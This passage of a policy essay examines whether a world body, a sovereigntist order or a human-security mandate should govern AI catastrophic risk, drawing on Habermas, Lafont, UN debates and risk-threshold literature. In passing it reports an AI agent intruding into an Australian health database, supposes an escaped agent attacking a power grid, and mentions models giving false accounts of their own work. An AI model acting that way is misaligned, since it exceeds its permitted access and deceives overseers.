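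Consent raises a further problem, because stopping AI development also affects people who haven't agreed to it. According to the panel's July report, AI has helped detect breast cancer earlier and sped up vaccine development. Supporters of inclusion can answer that withholding a future medicine is not the same wrong as endangering someone's life, and the distinction between positive and negative duties supports this. Their answer is less convincing when the people at risk could also benefit, because some of them might accept the risk for the benefit, and nobody has an obvious right to refuse it for them.

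The reply is strongest in extreme cases. If a developer goes ahead with a system that its own tests show it can't stop, judges don't need an exact probability to find the developer reckless. Similarly, the police enforce a blood alcohol limit that a legislature has set in advance, without knowing a drunk driver's exact chance of killing someone.

Someone would also have to write a limit for AI. Under Habermas's scheme, states could negotiate it at the transnational level, where he expects political bargaining, and the world organization could then enforce it as settled law. Some governments already want both functions, though not necessarily from the Security Council. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states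 when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX.

### Ranking the three classes of risk

AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction fit the argument best. A person who builds a contagious weapon intends a wrong that people everywhere condemn without having to weigh harms and benefits. The weapon could kill people in countries far from its maker. The concentration of computing power offers little protection, because a small group could misuse a model that someone else had trained and released. The main weakness is that the case that AI already helps people make biological weapons rests more on warnings than on demonstrated results. Amodei's proposed ban requires only a plain negative duty, but requiring developers to screen their models for dangerous knowledge would depend on the more disputable duty not to impose risks.

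The second case is destabilization between powers. A government that bombs its rival's data centres commits aggression, the first wrong on Habermas's list, and a minimal organization would forbid the attack whether or not AI had provoked it. If the rival had provoked the attack by building an AI system to track submarines, it would not clearly have breached any duty, because states have always sought military advantages. To prevent the crisis, governments would have to bargain over who may have which capabilities. They might well succeed without agreeing about the good life, but they would be making a political compromise rather than enforcing a duty they all already accepted.

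Loss of control fits least well, even though it produced the most striking incidents of 2026. The argument here relies entirely on the duty not to impose grave risks, which is clear only in extreme cases, such as when a developer carries on after its own tests show it can't stop its system. The duty applies much less clearly to a developer that believes, on evidence other experts dispute, that its safeguards will hold.

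## The case for leaving AI safety to national governments

A government can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose control by a world body, which is roughly Russia's view. The United States under President Donald Trump also opposes such control, though its officials are more doubtful about the danger. Both defend the sovereigntist position that each state should make its own rules for AI and accept outside obligations only by consent.

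### What American and Russian officials have said

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put the American case to the Security Council in September 2025 and again a year later. In 2025 he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the meeting. He said that a flourishing future would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and independent nations, not from bureaucratic management. Although he objected to international control as a remedy, he accepted that AI affects security, granting that its improper use could erode deterrence and destabilize relations between states.

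Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, interpreted Kratsios as rejecting any international oversight of military AI. Kratsios's words were narrower, and in the same speech he recommended diplomacy and deal-making.

In September 2026 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He accepted international dialogue but said it must not drift towards global governance, in the Council or anywhere else.

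Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Arab News, he said his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", while the Department of Justice watched it closely. He also said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and he criticized warnings that AI could "kill us all".

The previous American administration spoke differently. Its Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, told the Council that AI could threaten international peace and security, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

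Russia doubted from the start that the Council was the right forum. In July 2023, *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* said that the choice of the Council's chamber for the discussion "was not obvious to us". Polyanskiy called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace somewhat far-fetched. He claimed that an AI system he had asked agreed with him, although the answer he read out said that AI could pose a certain threat to international peace. He opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, and he opposed any country applying its AI rules beyond its borders.

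In September 2025 Russia told the UN Security Council that AI was too general a topic for its mandate and that Western states were overrepresented on it. Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, also warned that a race between rivals to develop AI might create existential risks, as the arms race did, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. He asked members not to extend Russia's view of the Council to the whole UN, which he thought should coordinate work on AI. Shang and Tan report that a year later Russia's deputy representative said states should set controls at the national level and called for inclusive, consensual dialogue between governments.

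### Four arguments for national control

Defenders of national control often run together four arguments that differ in strength.

The most important argument is about accountability. Rules on AI determine who bears a risk and who gains from it, and citizens can vote out a government that chooses badly, but not a world regulator. Habermas accepts much of this reasoning, since he denies the world organization any task that calls for open political choices. The argument is hard to answer when the gains and harms fall on the same people, as when a country decides whether its hospitals may use AI to diagnose patients.

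However, elected officials answer only to their own voters, not to the people abroad who share the risk. Governments that don't face competitive elections can't base their case on accountability to voters. Russia instead appeals to state sovereignty, which gives a government authority over its territory whether or not voters chose that government.

Another argument is that regulators must understand a technology before they control it. Polyanskiy said in 2023 that experts first had to determine the nature and scale of the risks, which might take more than a year. In 2026, Kratsios urged countries to develop their own capacity to understand and use the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Early rules may address the wrong dangers. If countries try different rules, each can learn from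 the others' mistakes.

Ignorance about the risks is a reason for research, though, and perhaps for delay. It is no reason to prefer national regulators to a global one, since both would be ignorant. Governments can also study the risks together, as they do through the UN's scientific panel, which Russia welcomed. Delay could be very harmful if the first clear proof of a danger were the catastrophe itself.

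Many governments also suspect that a global regime would serve somebody else's interests. Russia fears that Western states would use the Council to preserve their technological lead. Trump's remarks suggest the opposite worry, that the United States would lose its lead over China if it accepted restraints. Either fear could prove right, depending on the rules. A freeze on more capable models would protect whoever was ahead when it began, while requiring laboratories to admit foreign inspectors might help those behind to catch up.

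Negotiators would therefore have to decide whom the rules should favour. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily lead to national control. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly, dpa-AFX reports, but concluded that the world needed more cooperation on governing AI.

The last argument is that a single regulator can fail everywhere at once. Whether this favours national control depends on how far the harm spreads. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten countries each host a laboratory building a dangerous system, and that any testing method has a one in ten chance of missing the danger. If ten national regulators use independent methods, the chance that at least one system gets through is about 65 per cent. If one global regulator tests all ten systems by the same method, that chance falls to 10 per cent,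 but if one system gets through, all ten do.

Separate regulators make it very unlikely that all ten countries suffer at once if each system can harm only its own country. But a single regulator is much safer if any one system could kill people everywhere, so the argument is much weaker for AI catastrophe than for ordinary harms. It also counts only against replacing national regulators, because a global body that checked their work could catch mistakes they missed.

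A more serious worry is that a government or company could capture a world regulator and use it against competitors and critics in every country, with no independent regulator left to oppose it. Kratsios raised a similar worry in 2025, when he said that overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The danger grows with the regulator's powers, so it is greater for a body that licenses models than for one that collects incident reports.

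### Cooperation without a world regulator

Sovereigntists can accept a good deal of cooperation, as long as no outside body can overrule a government. Kratsios told the Council that his government was working with leading laboratories to test new models and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. Other governments could copy these practices. National institutes that test AI could compare methods and warn one another about dangerous results without giving up any authority.

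The most important recent example involves the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. Before the summit, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the two sides were discussing how to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

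ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts of the agreement that each government published. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November 2026. China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would be in November.

The leaders' remarks suggest they wanted different things from the agreement. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, whereas Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

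The announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, said in the same article that he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

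Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be about as much as relations between the United States and China would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

The channel could still prevent one kind of disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was not an act of war. But the channel would not give China any right to stop the experiment from which the agent escaped.

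### When one country's laboratory endangers another

Suppose a laboratory is training a system that a foreign government considers dangerous, and the host country refuses to intervene. Defenders of national control have to explain what the foreign government may do. It can ban the laboratory's products at home, but a ban would not protect its people from a system that escapes.

Australia has already faced a mild version of this problem. In September 2026, its prime minister announced an intrusion by an OpenAI agent, which had entered a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australian voters can punish their government for weak computer security, but they have no control over the American officials who supervise OpenAI.

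Sovereigntists can reply that international law already covers such cases. States are responsible for their own wrongful acts, and in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. The Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, dealt with something closer to an industrial accident, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the American state of Washington. Without the help of a world regulator, the tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded compensation and limited the smelter's future operation.

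That precedent suits incidents like the Australian one, where the damage is limited and investigators can trace it, but it is a poor fit for a catastrophe. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, which a country that fears an untested AI system does not yet have.

Deterrence can work earlier, because a government that can credibly threaten sanctions or sabotage gives its rival a reason to supervise its own laboratories. This works best against deliberate attacks, since the attacker can weigh the punishment in advance. Threats may also discourage carelessness, but only if officials in the host country recognize that a laboratory is being careless. Deterrence offers little to a country like Fiji, which can't credibly threaten the United States or China. Between nuclear powers, a threat to destroy data centres could also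 start the kind of war that a peace-and-security mandate exists to prevent.

Bilateral agreements are the most promising part of the case for relying on national governments, since the United States and China lead in frontier AI and each has reason to fear the other's accidents. If they agreed to test their most capable models and let each other verify the results, they could reduce the risk for everyone. The two governments are a long way from such an agreement, because an incident channel lets them warn each other of a danger but doesn't oblige anyone to remove it.

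Sovereigntists can answer that a world regulator would do no better against an unwilling great power. Today's Security Council could not order the United States to close a laboratory without American consent, and other governments would struggle to enforce such an order. This is a good reason to prefer a working agreement between the United States and China to a global rule that both ignore. The argument is less persuasive when the laboratory is in a weaker state that the great powers could compel to close it. Such a state would have the most reason to want a common rule, because under deterrence stronger governments would decide for themselves when its laboratories are too dangerous.

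## The case for a wider mandate based on human security

Many governments want common rules on AI mainly because they fear job losses, foreign control of their data and exclusion from the technology. A world body that dealt only with catastrophe would do nothing about these fears. The case for a wider mandate draws on the doctrine of human security, which defines security as protecting people from want, fear and indignity as well as protecting states from attack.

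### How the doctrine developed

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) brought the doctrine into UN policy with its *Human Development Report 1994*. The Cold War had ended, military budgets were falling, and UNDP wanted governments to spend the savings on development. It tied security to people rather than territories, and to development rather than arms. The chapter *New dimensions of human security* opens with Albert Einstein's remark that atomic energy had changed everything, and calls for another deep change in thinking, "from nuclear security to human security".

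UNDP listed seven broad kinds of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. According to *Human Security*, a summary by the Global Development Research Center, economic security includes a basic income and employment, and health security ranges from safe water to family planning. UNDP also proposed global taxes, a human security fund and an Economic Security Council. This council, its main remedy for economic threats, would be a separate body alongside the existing Security Council.

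The Commission on Human Security, chaired by Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen, tried to set a threshold in *Human Security Now* (2003). It defined human security as protecting the "vital core" of all human lives, the elementary rights and freedoms on which survival, livelihood and dignity depend. It declined to list what the core includes, because people and societies disagree about what is vital. The commission wanted governments to help people act for themselves as well as protect them.

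On 10 September 2012 the General Assembly adopted resolution 66/290 by consensus, giving human security a meaning all governments could accept. Governments affirmed people's right to live in freedom and dignity, free from poverty and despair. They also agreed that human security does not involve the threat or use of force or coercive measures, does not replace state security, and places no additional legal obligations on states. These conditions are awkward for anyone who wants to use human security to widen a peace-and-security mandate, because such a mandate differs from others in its power to coerce.

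UNDP applied the doctrine to newer dangers in *New Threats to Human Security in the Anthropocene* (2022). It estimated that six in seven people had felt insecure even before the COVID-19 pandemic. It treated digital technology as a major threat, along with violent conflict, inequality and weak health systems. It also added solidarity between people in different countries to the commission's aims of protection and empowerment. The report came out nine months before ChatGPT, so it contains little about the dangers of today's frontier AI.

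### What the doctrine implies for AI

A data-entry clerk in Nairobi may well lose her job to AI within a few years. Her government may use it to watch her, a bank's software may refuse her a loan, and strangers may use it to manipulate her vote. An AI catastrophe may never happen. Supporters of a wider mandate argue that if security means the safety of persons, a world body that guards only against catastrophe protects her from a danger that rich states fear but ignores the harms she is likely to suffer.

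Leaders of developing countries have told the Security Council much the same. In September 2025 Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. The continent's internet coverage was 38 per cent, while the world average was above 68 per cent. He said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled that earlier inventions had helped others to enslave and kill Africans. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with so much power.

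China asked in 2025 for AI development to become more inclusive. A year later its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, dpa-AFX reports. He also criticized attempts to divide countries into rival technological camps, saying that incompatible standards would endanger global security. China has its own interest in this position, because it is the second-largest AI power and its companies would gain from wider markets and fewer American restrictions.

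India's ambassador made a related complaint on 24 November 2026, criticizing governments that deny others technology and use export controls and licensing to gain strategic advantage, according to ETV Bharat. He said countries of the Global South should have a say in how AI is developed and regulated, and should not be mere consumers. At the same meeting, Guterres warned that an "AI divide" could cause other divides, according to Yeni Şafak. He said poorer countries have had little say in how such technologies develop, even though the effects on their societies and economies will grow.

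India's complaint exposes a problem with a narrow mandate. To prevent a catastrophe, a world body might restrict the sale of advanced chips or require licences for frontier models, as Bengio has asked governments to do. These measures could slow development in poorer countries, but officials whose only task was preventing catastrophe would have little reason to consider the hospitals and businesses that went without AI.

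But poor countries also have reason to fear catastrophe, because an engineered epidemic would probably kill a larger share of people in countries with few doctors and little vaccine. These speakers mostly asked for access, a voice and common regulation, none of which requires the Council to gain powers over employment or trade. India wanted cooperation that respects national priorities. The published accounts of the speeches mention no request for protection from surveillance by one's own government, although political security is one of UNDP's seven kinds of human security.

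Russia gave a different reason for treating inequality as a security matter. It told the Council in 2025 that AI could take over nearly 40 per cent of the world's jobs and that richer countries would gain more, which might lead to social tensions and new conflicts. Russia attributed the figure to the International Monetary Fund, but the Fund had estimated only that AI would affect about 40 per cent of jobs, replacing some workers and helping others. The existing mandate would already cover any war that unemployment caused. Russia gave no evidence that unemployment usually leads to war, which would be needed to justify a mandate over unemployment itself.

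### Lafont's criticism of Habermas

Habermas would leave jobs and access to technology to bargaining among large powers and regional unions. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Pluralism and Global Justice* (2011) that he has no good reason to separate such matters from human rights.

Lafont finds two accounts of human rights protection in his work. In some passages it means only preventing atrocities such as genocide, by force if necessary. In others it means achieving the human rights goals of the UN Charter, which require at least minimal social and economic conditions. On the narrow account, nobody is responsible for securing those conditions. The world organization may not act on them, and the large powers may bargain over them or ignore them. Ending severe poverty then becomes a worthy but optional goal for governments, like protecting coral reefs.

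She also attacks the appeal to negative duties. A government can fulfil its duty not to commit genocide by doing nothing, but a world organization that stops a government from committing genocide has to send soldiers, spend money and protect civilians, perhaps for years. These are demanding positive duties. If people everywhere can accept them in response to genocide, the fact that economic protection also requires action is no reason to exclude it.

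Habermas could answer that genocide is a uniquely terrible wrong. Lafont argues that scale alone does not make it so terrible, since natural disasters also kill vast numbers of people. In her view, genocide is so terrible because people cause it, the victims have done nothing to deserve it and often cannot defend themselves, and outsiders could prevent it. She argues that some economic rules cause harms that share these features.

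Her main example is the TRIPS agreement of 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that gave drug companies twenty-year monopolies on new medicines. She argues that it stopped poor countries from supplying cheap copies of AIDS drugs while about 3 million people a year were dying of the disease. In 2001, 39 companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that made copies easier to obtain. They had faced pressure that included a petition signed by 300,000 people from more than 130 countries. Lafont sees this as the same shared outrage on which Habermas bases the world organization's authority.

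The example is less clear-cut than she suggests. TRIPS allowed governments to license copies in some circumstances, and weak health systems also kept patients from treatment. The example still shows that a trade rule can contribute to mass death and that people in many countries can recognize that this is wrong.

Habermas also excludes economic problems because law and force cannot solve them against a state's will. Lafont replies that atrocities are no different, since states were unwilling to stop the killings in Rwanda and Darfur. She is only partly right, because troops could have saved many lives in Rwanda if governments had sent them, whereas no army can abolish poverty. But the states that made a patent rule can change it by agreement, without force. Habermas's reason for excluding poverty is therefore a poor reason for excluding patent rules like TRIPS.

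In *Global Governance and Human Rights* (2012), Lafont adds an example of a government that had a duty it lacked the power to fulfil. In 2010 Bill Clinton told a Senate committee that he regretted pushing Haiti to cut its tariffs on American rice when he was president. The cuts had helped farmers in Arkansas and hurt those in Haiti, which lost much of its capacity to feed itself. Under the usual reading of human rights law, only Haiti's government had a duty to protect Haitians' right to food, and it could not realistically defy the trade rules and its lenders. AI could create the same problem. Kenya's government has a duty to protect the clerk in Nairobi, but it has little control over the foreign companies whose products may replace her.

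Habermas was already close to part of this view. In the manuscript of his 2005 essay, he writes that collective security now extends to the resources people need to enjoy their formal liberties. Lafont quotes a further concession from 2007, in which Habermas wanted the General Assembly to debate principles of justice that would guide bargaining on the world economy. These would include the conditions people need to make effective use of their equal rights. He still kept this debate separate from the bargaining. Lafont answers that principles guide policy only if they can rule some policies out, and that a world organization that rules policies out is already making political decisions.

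She is right that the two levels cannot be kept wholly apart. But her argument does not lead to sanctions or troops for every economic harm, because she thinks harms with political causes need political remedies, such as changing the rules of trade. For AI, her view would support reviewing patents, export controls and safety rules for their effects on basic rights, and a security body would not have to do the reviewing.

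### Whether the concept excludes anything

In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), the political scientist Roland Paris argued that the doctrine's definitions take in everything from physical safety to psychological well-being, and so give governments no help in choosing between goals. He suspected that the vagueness was useful because it let governments and aid groups with different causes support the same slogan. The commission's "vital core" of 2003 answers him only in part, because the commission did not list what belongs to that core and each government can decide for itself.

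Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde raise a different problem in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to their theory of securitization, leaders can present an issue as a threat to survival and, if the audience accepts the claim, break rules that would otherwise bind them, for example by acting in secret or suspending rights. This takes the issue out of ordinary politics, where people can argue about it and vote on it. They do not deny that threats can be real, but they generally prefer to return issues to ordinary politics when possible. A government that declared AI-related unemployment a security threat, for instance, might ban strikes at data centres.

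Supporters of human security can cite resolution 66/290, which rules out coercion. This addresses much of the worry about emergency powers, but it also removes the reason for involving a security body, because development agencies and the General Assembly could already do almost all of the work that doesn't require coercion.

The strength of the two objections depends on the harm. Suppose first that a group uses AI to design a virus that kills millions of people. Any sensible definition of security would include this, so Paris's charge does not apply. Securitization is still a danger, because a government could use fear of the virus to silence critics or hide its own research. But ordinary politics may be too slow to stop an outbreak, and emergency measures with clear limits would be worth that risk.

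A government that uses face recognition and phone records to find and imprison members of a religious minority does a grave wrong on a smaller scale. Treating this as a security matter need not extend the mandate to every security camera or employer who reads staff emails, because mass persecution is a recognizable threshold. Governments often justify surveillance on security grounds, so treating persecution as a security matter can also help the persecutors. But the minority loses little if the issue is taken out of ordinary politics, because its own government has already shut it out of them. The example withstands both objections, but it does not require a wider mandate, because international law already treats persecution on this scale as a crime against humanity, which falls within the human rights half of a minimal organization's task.

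Suppose call centres in Manila replace most of their workers with AI. If this is a threat to security, so is every mine closure, and Paris's objection succeeds. The workers need unemployment pay and new jobs, and somebody has to decide who will pay for them. Workers and employers should be able to argue openly over that decision, and emergency powers would make that harder. If lost wages led to famine, the famine might justify international action, but so might a famine caused by drought.

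Whether the mandate should cover exclusion from AI is harder to decide, because the security body might cause that exclusion. A country that never had many chips has a claim to help through development policy, but one that loses access to medical AI because the body restricted chips can say the body has harmed its people. The duty not to do harm applies to the body too, so even a mandate confined to catastrophe would need a rule requiring officials to weigh the harm their restrictions do to poorer countries and to reduce it where they can.

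## The case that AI safety cannot be separated from values

People who want a world body whose only task is to prevent AI catastrophe usually assume that its officials could separate safety from questions about how to live, which sceptics say no one can do. If the sceptics are right, Habermas's theory counts against giving the world organization this task, because he allows it no work that requires open political choices.

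Sceptics start from the meaning of risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk that combines uncertainty about an activity's consequences with their severity for "something that humans value". Engineers can estimate how often a dam will fail, but anyone who calls the dam safe is also judging that the remaining danger is acceptable. A regulator can accept that danger on behalf of the people living below the dam, forbid the dam and give up their electricity, or set no rule and leave the decision to the builder. On this view, every safety rule settles a question of value, and a world authority on AI safety would be making policy for everyone while presenting it as a technical matter.

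### How values enter the science

The philosopher Richard Rudner's argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) implies that scientists cannot just report how likely a catastrophe is and leave all the value judgments to the governments that decide whether to accept the risk. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

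Some philosophers objected that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can state its probability instead. Rudner answered that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. His answer is incomplete, because she can also give a range or say how much she trusts each estimate. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele concedes that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

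Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas argues that scientists take this risk long before they report a result. Her main example is a study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote, and the new count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

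In a study of whether dioxin causes cancer, a pathologist who records every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than a pathologist who records them all as cancer. Missed cancers lead to lax rules and more illness, while false alarms impose needless costs on industry. How a pathologist should record doubtful growths therefore depends partly on which error is worse. Officials who see only the final count can't tell how she recorded them.

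People who test AI systems face similar choices. When a model gives a false account of its own work, an evaluator can record it as an honest error or as an attempt to deceive. Recording doubtful cases as deception will make the model look more dangerous. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that social and political values should influence how people define artificial general intelligence, because the choice of definition could have large social effects. An authority would need a definition before it could regulate such systems.

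Douglas holds that values can affect how much evidence scientists require but can't serve as evidence, so scientists still can't conclude whatever they like. Evaluators can also report doubtful cases separately, which lets governments see how much the results depend on them. That would leave fewer hidden value judgements in the science, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about the results.

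### Five decisions for a safety authority

The most basic safety decision is how much risk to accept. Estimating the probability and size of a harm is technical, but setting the limit requires a value judgment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the accepted chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Under the Dutch rule for nuclear power, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The rule therefore treats 1,000 deaths at once as worse than 1,000 separate deaths, a view that someone can reject without making a factual mistake.

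AI companies mostly do not state how much risk they will accept. In May 2024, 16 of them promised to define when severe risks become intolerable, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). However, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers usually specify which model abilities would trigger extra precautions, rather than how much harm they accept and how often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its framework referred to an "acceptable" level of risk without defining one. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it says so. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose that level,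 because the harm may fall on outsiders.

An authority that orders a delay must also decide who may be harmed by it. Researchers can try to estimate how many people would die waiting for new medicines and how much safer the system would become, but whether it is acceptable to make those people wait for everyone else's safety is a question of value. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to lose from delay. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for a safer system, but an 85-year-old would probably die before then and could not be compensated.

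Another decision is which knowledge to withhold from AI models. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, and whether this works is a technical question. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. What to withhold is a question of values, because the same virology helps both terrorists and vaccine researchers. Giving full access only to staff of recognized laboratories would exclude most terrorists, but it would also exclude many honest scientists in countries with few such laboratories, and somebody has to decide how much those scientists' work matters.

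Whether developers may publish a model's weights raises a similar problem. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The technical question is how much danger publication adds, including whether users can restore abilities the developer tried to remove. Ziosi and colleagues report that they often can. Publication also lets universities and small countries use AI without a foreign company's permission. Two people could agree on every technical finding and still disagree about publication because one worries more about terrorism and the other worries more about monopoly.

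Even deciding whether a model "adds danger" requires choosing a baseline. Companies compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If each company uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows.

Finally, the authority must decide what counts as human control. Engineers can measure how quickly operators can stop a system and how often their attempts fail, but they can't determine which humans should be in control, or whether a person must approve each action or only be able to switch the system off. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, and so have 22 governments in a joint declaration. A ministry that could override every model in its country would satisfy one reading of that phrase, but its critics would fear that power.

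### A two-year delay

An example with invented numbers shows how facts and values combine. A company is ready to release a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive. Two more years of safety work would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of lives saved by waiting is 8.3 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000), or about 7.5 million. But the system would also help researchers develop new medicines, and 4 million people would die because those medicines came two years late. On these numbers, the delay would save about 3.5 million more lives than it would lose.

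If the initial risk is 1 in 2,500, the delay saves only about 2.5 million lives by the same calculation. It then causes 1.5 million more deaths than it prevents, so the answer reverses. The break-even point is a risk of about 1 in 1,700. Koessler and her colleagues describe current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, so experts could easily disagree by more than the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,500.

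The disagreement over the initial risk is about a fact, though nobody can measure it well. It is also a factual question whether two years of work would make the system safer, and whether the medicines would save 4 million people. The authority might have to decide before anyone could answer these questions. If it went ahead and the higher estimate was right, the expected net loss would be 3.5 million lives. If it waited and the lower estimate was right, the expected net loss would be 1.5 million. An authority that wanted only to save the most lives should therefore wait if it thought the higher estimate had more than about a 30 per cent chance of being right. These figures illustrate Rudner's point that the evidence the authority needs depends on how bad each mistake would be.

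Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. At a risk of 1 in 2,500, going ahead saves the most lives, but people could still reach different verdicts:

- Someone who thinks it is worse to kill strangers than to fail to save patients might count each death in the catastrophe as two. The 2.5 million expected deaths then weigh as much as 5 million, and she would wait.
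- Someone who counts years of life would also wait if the patients were mostly old. If catastrophe victims lose 40 years each and patients lose 10, the delay saves 100 million years and costs 40 million.
- Someone who gives priority to the sick would go ahead, because they bear the cost of waiting.
- Someone who applies the limit for British nuclear plants would refuse the risk however good the medicines were. That limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public. A catastrophe that kills everyone exposes each person to the full risk, so 1 in 2,500 in a single year would be four times the limit.

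The interests of future generations could outweigh all these considerations. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be worthwhile to someone who counts everyone who might ever live, if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Governments may also count fewer people than the example does. A reply in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. Suppose a country of 83 million people would receive the medicines first. At the higher risk, delay would prevent about 75,000 deaths among its citizens but might cause 100,000. A government that counted only its own people would go ahead, although the world as a whole would gain by waiting. This is an argument for making the decision jointly, but it depends on the value judgement that foreign lives count equally.

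### When different values give the same answer

The sceptics are right that safety rules rest on values, but so do laws against murder and the ban on aggressive war. Habermas wanted the world organization to act on values too, namely the moral duties that people everywhere recognize. To exclude AI safety from its mandate, the sceptics must also show that the relevant values are in dispute, and whether they are depends on how large the risk is.

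If the company's system had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, and a two-year delay would reduce the chance to 1 in 100, waiting would save about 750 million expected lives. If the delay also caused 4 million deaths by holding up new medicines, someone who accepted these figures could reject it only by counting each of those deaths as being as bad as nearly 190 deaths in the catastrophe. Most people who add up lives would wait, and so would most people who forbid imposing grave risks without consent. A patient with a year to live might disagree, but waiting would be right under almost every general system of values.

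Bostrom's paper is the most serious challenge to this reply. In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would raise this to 1,400 by preventing ageing. If the chance of killing everyone is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true of any risk below about 97 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* is less extreme, but expresses surprise at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

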